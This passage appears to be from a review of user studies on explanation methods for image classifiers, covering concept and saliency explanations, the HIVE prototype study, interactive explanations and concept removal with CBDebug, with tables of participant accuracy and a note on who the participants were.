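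| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute, so the display misled them. Their written answers suggest this happened because many expected a relevant feature to have its own highlighted region, but the highlights often covered the whole animal. Colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal could indicate any of them.

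Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but some people noticed slight changes in the background and wrongly concluded that it mattered. Overall, the advantage of counterfactuals over the plain grid was not statistically significant.

Participants in all three groups also tended to reason in absolutes. Some argued that colour could not matter because both classes contained blue animals, and most of them missed the colour bias. An auditor could make the same mistake with ambulances by ruling out blue sky as a factor after seeing it above a few vans.

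This is strong evidence against showing unnamed concepts as highlighted regions when features overlap, but weaker evidence against concept explanations in general. The researchers tested only one method, and its five concepts correlated weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). A list of words such as "colour" and "leg position" would have avoided the confusion, provided the words were correct. SECA's annotators face the same difficulty as the participants.

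### Predicting the next answer

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well 1,150 crowd workers could predict a classifier's output. They explained the classifier with saliency maps rather than concepts, and developed the procedure and utility score that the CRAFT researchers later adopted.

In the last round of the husky and wolf task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9 percent for those without maps. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utility of 1.34. A control group studied maps computed from the pictures alone. Their average utility was 0.95, so the Grad-CAM maps did more than make people look harder at the pictures.

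Maps helped with the huskies and with a task involving two families of leaves, but not with two kinds of fox that the network often confused. The best type of map also depended on the task. Plain derivative maps were among the least useful for huskies but among the most useful for leaves.

To look for a reason, Colin and colleagues measured how faithful the maps were by removing the pixels marked as important and tracking the class score. More faithful maps were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure with foxes either. Similarity was a better explanation, as the maps helped less the more alike the marked areas looked in the two classes. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to prove it.

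Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts on the same three tasks and found that, like the maps, they helped with huskies and leaves but not with foxes. If maps fail with similar classes because they show where to look but not what to look for, concepts should have done better.

Colin and colleagues' positive results seem to contradict Sixt and colleagues' finding that neither explanation clearly beat a plain grid. The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of fault. The husky classifier relied on snow or grass, which a map or a patch can isolate because it is separate from the animal. In the invented animals, the colour bias was on the animal itself. An auditor can therefore expect explanations to be more helpful for detecting reliance on the blue sky behind an ambulance than on the shade of orange on its side.

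The tasks also differ. Sixt and colleagues asked people to say what a classifier relies on, which people may be unable to do even after learning to predict its answers. They avoided asking whether a model was ready for use, because participants in their pilot studies had approved models they knew to be biased.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. The paper reports 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. On average, the workers' experience with machine learning was between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

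The researchers tested two methods that produce heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two that use prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. A prototype is a patch from a training image that the network compares with parts of a new image. Prototypes resemble unnamed concepts, but they are built into ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so these two are not post-hoc methods.

In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions with their explanations and chose the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

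| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct choice among four (network was right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every explanation method, participants accepted more than half of the network's wrong answers. When they had to choose among four predictions, they did better than chance if the network was right. When it was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, their accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 percent, about chance.

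The same participants nevertheless valued having explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percent more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 percent more accurate for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

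*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague ideas on a fine-grained scale, which it argues makes the ratings unreliable. It also objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one was activated, so participants do not follow the process the network uses. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because participants in pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. The criticism weakens the results for the two prototype methods but not for Grad-CAM, where the same problem appeared. For an auditor, HIVE's main limitation is that it tested only explanations of individual predictions.

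### Labels, sliders and edited pictures

In crowd experiments from 2021, explanations that balanced coarse and fine concepts helped people estimate a classifier's predictions. For ambulances, such an explanation might list "markings" and "background" together with a few details such as "cross" and "blue sky".

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, let people adjust the explanation themselves. Their 24 participants all had academic or research affiliations, but varied in their knowledge of machine learning and of birds. Each tried 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, covering heatmaps, concepts and prototypes. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

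- Filtering provided a slider for hiding less important items.
- Overlays showed the name or position of a bird's part when the user pointed at it.
- Counterfactuals let the user change six parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and the explanation changed.

Participants preferred overlays to the static version and found that overlays made it easier to connect concepts with the picture. Twelve said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. A slider could also cut a longer list to the maximum of about 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

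Twelve participants found counterfactuals overwhelming, since six parts with two options each give 64 possible birds, but 20 found them useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general. Static concept explanations had confused 16 people, and six participants cleared up their confusion by editing the bird and watching what happened. So the version people liked best was not the one they used most to explore the classifier.

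These are ratings and interviews about invented explanations, so they don't show whether anyone understood a real classifier better. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the versions.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest allowing only one edit at a time, as participants already did in 61 of 72 trials. This would make the tool easier to use but would hide the effects of combined edits. With the coloured stamps on the pedestrian photographs, changing a white date to yellow switches the classifier's answer from "woman" to "man", and so does adding the time. Only someone who makes both changes will see the answer return to "woman". A better design for an auditor might show the original, each change alone, and both changes together, side by side.

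### Removing unwanted concepts

People can also act on an explanation directly. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to remove concepts irrelevant to the task from models that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and pets as cats or dogs. These were concept bottleneck models, which derive the class from a list of concepts, so deleting a concept changes the model itself.

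One model, PIP-Net, displayed its concepts as image patches, and the other, Post-hoc CBM, displayed them as words. The students first read about a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. They then marked concepts such as bamboo or a lake for removal. The researchers measured accuracy in the group where each model did worst, for example waterbirds on land:

| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then retrained | CBDebug |
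|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, pets | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, pets | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed the other model, which had few concepts left to use. Ordinary retraining could bring the problem back in another form. After the students removed concepts such as "harbor" and "lake", one retrained model relied on "water" instead.

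CBDebug, the researchers' own method, also changes the training data. It measures how strongly each training image shows the removed concepts, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairings of concepts and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that an image's pairing comes from the shuffled set, the image receives this weight:

weight = η / (1 − η)

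A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. A waterbird on water might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights, so that these concepts no longer predict the label and the model has to learn more from the birds.

These results show that people's judgements about concepts can improve a model, although the results varied a lot between runs (the 51.9 percent figure has a standard deviation of 16.2). Pairs of students agreed on 97.9 percent of the patches for birds and 82.4 percent for pets, but on only 51.4 and 44.8 percent of the words. Words are therefore not always clearer than pictures, though PIP-Net's longer list may have raised its agreement figures if most of the concepts on it were obviously harmless.

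Unlike the participants in the railway experiment, the students readily objected to backgrounds. The students saw each concept separately, knew that some were probably spurious, and had to judge each one. They also knew more about computer science, so the two studies don't show which of these differences mattered. An auditor of an existing ambulance classifier can ask people to make the same judgments, but cannot simply delete "sky" from a network that has no list of concepts.

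### Who the participants were

None of these groups represents non-experts in general:

| Study | Participants | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Müller | 33 people from a university pool | Liking |
| Müller and Klausing | 59 people from a university pool | Liking |
| Sixt and colleagues | 240 crowd workers with degrees | Finding a fault |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 crowd workers | Predicting the output |
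| Kim and colleagues | 950 crowd workers | Recognising wrong answers |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | 24 people in academia or research | Liking |
| Enouen and Galhotra | 6 computer science graduate students | Correcting a fault |

Crowd workers usually spend only a few minutes on a task (five to eight in Colin and colleagues' study), whereas an auditor might spend days on a classifier. Crowd workers also have no stake in the result, while the bird-app users in the Merlin interviews wanted explanations that would help them with their own photographs. Technical experience does not remove the difficulty, since the developers who debugged a bird classifier in 2022 rarely looked for faults when its answers were correct.

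Knowledge of the subject can change what counts as a fault. Müller and Klausing treated the background as irrelevant because their photographs came from a railway testing facility and differed only superficially. On a real line, train drivers use the surroundings to judge danger, so a driver might reasonably prefer an AI that takes them into account.
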